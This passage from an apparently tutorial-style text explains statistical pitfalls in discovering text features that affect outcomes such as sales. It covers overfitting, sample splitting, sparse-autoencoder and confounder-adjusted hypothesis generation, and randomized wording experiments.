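Searching through thousands of words will turn up some that seem to affect sales, even if none do. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 listings and 10,000 words, each word appears in half the listings, and none affects sales. If log sales have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each word's estimated effect is 0.063. If the analyst picks the 150 words with the largest estimated effects, each will seem to change log sales by at least 0.15, or about 17 percent more sales for words that seem to help. In a new sample, the average estimated effect of these words will be close to zero.

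Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, describe a second problem that would exist even without overfitting. Analysts rarely know which text features they want to measure until they have read some of the data. A different sample, or a different random assignment of texts in an experiment, could lead them to choose different features. Statisticians judge an estimate by how it would vary if the study were repeated, but if each repetition measures something different, there is no single quantity to estimate.

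They illustrate this with an experiment on four people. If treated, the first two would write about candidates' morals and the other two about polarization. If untreated, the first two would write about taxes and the other two about immigration. When only the first two receive the treatment, the researcher sees only morals and immigration. When only the first and third receive it, all four topics appear. The topics the researcher finds, and so the effects they can estimate, depend on who happened to receive the treatment.

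Splitting the data solves both problems, though it leaves less data for each stage. The analyst explores the training texts freely, settles on a word list, and then uses the test texts once. Egami and colleagues suggest an even split by default, with more training texts if the features are hard to discover and more test texts if the effects are small. The analyst must also use only the training texts to decide how to prepare the text, such as which tokens to include in the vocabulary.

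The researchers followed this rule themselves in a survey experiment about punishments for illegal immigration. After applying their topics to the test responses, they found that some labels were inaccurate. Relabelling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they reran the experiment with 1,094 new participants.

They also applied their procedure to 113,424 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, using 10 percent to discover features and 90 percent to estimate effects. Complaints about mortgages, credit reports or credit cards were more likely to get a prompt response, while those that told a story or gave detailed documentation were less likely to get one.

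The second result raises doubts about how the 2018 lexicon study interpreted its words. Its best list for complaints included "submitted", "ago" and a placeholder for dates, which Pryzant and colleagues took as signs that a writer had been proactive and was therefore more likely to get a timely response. But their ranking rule doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the chance of a response. Pryzant and colleagues also control for the financial product, while Egami and colleagues estimate its effect.

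Sample splitting doesn't remove confounding. If a famous brand sells well in the training listings, it will probably sell well in the test listings too, so its name will pass any test that doesn't control for brand.

### Features found with language models

More recent methods look for features that people can describe in a sentence, instead of single words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained model to turn each text into a vector, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors. This network represents each vector using a few active features from a much larger set. The lasso then selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each selected feature after reading texts with different levels of it.

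Another language model labeled held-out texts to test 20 descriptions on each of three datasets. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 were significant predictors after correction for multiple tests, compared with at most 24 for three other methods. Reviews that mentioned food safety problems, for example, had lower ratings.

The selection step has no term for a confounder, so on congressional speeches the method can select a topic that is more common in one party because of where that party's members come from. Movva and colleagues found that 28 of 33 significant descriptions remained significant after they controlled for phrases from an earlier study. This suggests that the descriptions add information beyond those phrases, but not that they are free of confounding.

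Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) add a control for confounders in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. They cite earlier work in which references to national parks predicted a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states. One of their methods groups texts by the confounder, subtracts each group's average from both the outcome and the features, and gives small groups extra weight. The lasso then selects features from what is left. Residualizing both the outcome and the features avoids the underestimate that comes from residualizing the outcome alone.

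The test used two sets of congressional bill summaries with known differences between them. The target differences were in social policy, which made up only a fifth of the first set in the hardest case. The method scored 0.73 out of 1 for similarity between its descriptions and the true differences, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary lasso. Giving a language model the confounder's labels in its prompt did not consistently help.

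Subtracting averages doesn't help when a feature has opposite effects in different groups, like the jokes that helped a cheap brand and hurt a premium one. For this case, Xu and colleagues add the product of each feature and the confounder to the regression, so each feature's effect can differ between groups. This raised the similarity score from 0.48 to 0.60, while subtracting averages gave no significant improvement.

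The evidence from real data is more limited. Researchers familiar with congressional speeches or mathematics lessons rated the descriptions that only one method had found. Those found with the control averaged 3.10 out of 5 and those found without it averaged 2.50, but each average covers only five descriptions and two raters per dataset. The raters judged how useful the descriptions seemed, not whether they identified causes. Xu and colleagues stress that their methods can't correct for confounders that the researcher leaves out.

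*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders, but doesn't filter features by how well they predict an outcome. The features come from an autoencoder trained on other texts, so the analyst's data don't influence which features exist. The analyst then has to correct for testing many features, and fixing the features in advance doesn't remove confounding.

### Randomly rewriting texts

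The strongest test is an experiment that randomizes the wording. A marketplace could show half of a listing's visitors the original description and the other half the same description with one phrase added. Both groups would see the same product, brand, price and photographs, and random assignment would balance everything else about the visitors, recorded or not. A difference in sales beyond chance would have to come from the added phrase.

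Movva and colleagues had data close to this from the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers one of two headlines for the same article. A difference in clicks therefore could not be due to the article or to which readers saw each headline. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock attracted more clicks, and those with a question for the reader attracted fewer.

Even so, Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single features, so headlines that mention surprise may also be shorter or more specific. Egami and colleagues explain that randomising complete texts identifies a feature's effect only if the text's other features are unrelated to it or don't affect the outcome. An earlier version of their paper, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018), describes two candidate biographies that mention military service, one of which adds that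 the candidate was dishonourably discharged. A researcher who records only whether a biography mentions service would treat them as the same.

The seller should therefore add the same phrase to many different listings and leave the rest of each description unchanged. Some visitors should see a neutral phrase of the same length instead, in case any extra text affects sales.

If 5 percent of visitors normally buy, such an experiment needs about 31,000 visitors per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 5.5 percent at the usual significance level. No seller could test 10,000 words this way, but a good lexicon can narrow them to the few most worth testing.

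The same design could compare selection methods. Researchers could take 20 phrases selected by adversarial training and 20 selected by a regression that includes the confounders, add each phrase to randomly chosen listings, and see which set raises sales more. Pryzant and colleagues did not run such an experiment in their 2017 and 2018 studies.
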